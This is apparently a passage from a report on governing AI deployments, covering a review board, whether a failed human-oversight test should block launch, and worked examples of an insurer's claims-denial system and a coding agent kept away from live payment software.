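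> The review board may approve, limit, refuse or suspend any Level 3 or Level 4 workflow. People who would gain from a launch may present it but may not vote on it. Only the company's directors may overrule a refusal, and they must give written reasons. Before launch, someone outside the project team checks that the team has made every change the board required. Each year, the company publishes how many proposals the board approved unchanged, approved with changes and refused, and describes the most important changes.

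### Must a failed test block the launch?

By the EDPS's standard, a system that needs frequent human intervention isn't ready for production. The EDPS doesn't define "frequent", but it would be hard to argue that a claims system that wrongly denies 24 patients a day is ready.

That principle concerns the system's errors, while a failed oversight test shows that reviewers don't catch them. The case for blocking a launch is strongest when the system is unsafe without reviewers and the reviewers miss most of its mistakes, because little else then protects patients. A system that is safe enough without reviewers could still launch even if its reviewers fail the test.

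The main argument against blocking is that delay does harm if the old process is worse. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board noted that a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to control risks such as fraud. Suppose a bank's current checks miss 100 thefts a day and a new system would miss 60. The bank's reviewers fail their test because they overlook half of the accounts the system wrongly freezes. If the bank waits 60 days to retrain them, about 2,400 more thefts will succeed. Many customers would reasonably prefer a short freeze to losing their savings.

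This argument is good when the bank has measured both processes. But companies often test only the new one and assume the old one is worse. They may also compare the number of errors without considering who suffers them. If the new system wrongly freezes the accounts of people who recently moved to the country, those people are harmed while everyone else is protected. A launch can also be hard to reverse, because the company may have dismissed the staff who ran the old process.

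The best rule is to block the design that failed but let the board approve a safer version, such as one that handles fewer kinds of cases. The board should allow the failed design itself only if a test on the same cases clearly shows it would cause less serious harm than the old process, including to the groups most at risk. Permission should expire after 90 days, and the company should keep the old process ready until then. This rule is less strict than Green's position, but it still puts the burden of proof on the company.

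### The claims system goes before the board

Suppose the insurer had this policy before it bought the claims system. Forty nurses decide all 1,200 claims a day, spending 12 minutes on each claim. The head of claims proposes to buy the system and keep only four nurses to confirm its 240 daily denials. The board compares her proposal with the policy and requires six changes before she can sign the contract.

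| Proposal | Clause that forces a change | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, because a nurse makes the final decision | Rate the workflow as if nobody reviews it | Level 3 for routine denials, Level 4 for urgent ones |
| Nurses read the system's summary | Reviewers work from original records | The vendor adds the full medical file to the screen |
| Four nurses | Enough capacity at the tested time per case | Ten nurses |
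| An "approve all" button | No bulk confirmation | The vendor removes the button |
| Unreviewed letters go out at 6 p.m. | No release of unreviewed outputs | Letters wait for a complete decision record |
| Only the vendor can switch the system off | Independent stop authority | The duty officer can stop all of it or only the denials |

The staffing change costs the most. Four nurses have a combined 24 hours a day for review, less than half the time the required checks take. The insurer still needs 30 fewer nurses than before, so the system remains worth buying.

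The insurer then runs a trial on past claims, so no patient gets a denial letter. Without the system, the nurses wrongly deny about 10 routine claims on a normal day, and the board sets this as the limit. The system would wrongly deny about 22. In the trial, the nurses catch 48 of 120 such errors, or 40%, so about 13 wrongful denials would reach patients every day. Even if the nurses caught 49%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 11 would reach patients, which is still over the limit.

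The board refuses the launch. The head of claims can't use the argument about delay, because the old process harms fewer patients. She finds that the screen opens at the system's summary and that many nurses barely look at the file. The vendor changes the screen to open at the file, and nurses now have to search for evidence in favour of the claim. In a second trial with new cases, they catch 78 of 120 errors, or 65%. About eight wrongful denials a day (roughly six to ten) would reach patients, so routine denials pass.

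Urgent denials don't meet the board's requirement of convincing evidence that reviewers catch at least 80% of errors. The nurses and doctors catch 17 of the 20 errors in the test, or 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 64%. The board therefore lets the system approve urgent claims but not recommend denying them. Any urgent claim the system can't approve goes to two people, who decide without a recommendation. The head of claims can return to the board with a larger test.

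The redesign delays the launch by six weeks, during which the insurer pays 30 nurses it had planned to do without. Without the test, wrongful routine denials would have risen by about a third, and the insurer would probably have believed that its nurses were preventing such errors.

### The coding agent goes before the board

The engineering team proposes to give the coding agent access to the live payment software and have an engineer approve each of its 500 daily requests. The agent's permissions put it in Level 4. The capacity clause rules out this approval process because the engineer would have about a minute to review each request.

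When reviewers don't have enough time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests limiting in advance what the system may do instead of queuing its actions for approval. The board therefore removes the agent's access to live payments. The agent can work freely in a test environment, and two engineers must separately approve each release to the payment software. The release software enforces the two-approval rule, and the engineers test it by trying to release a faulty change with only one approval.

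Microsoft introduced GitHub Copilot, its own coding assistant, to its engineers in a similar way. A few teams tried it first, and more sensitive code had extra restrictions, such as limits on which AI models engineers could use. AI-written code also had to pass the usual reviews and technical barriers before it went live.

Three months later, the insurer's engineers want the agent to convert customers' bank details over a weekend, which requires live access. The board grants a 48-hour exception. A named engineer is responsible for it, a tested backup is the substitute safeguard, and the agent's password expires automatically on Sunday night. When the vendor replaces the agent's model in the autumn, the board's approval doesn't cover the new version, so the agent goes back to the test environment until the engineers repeat the release tests.
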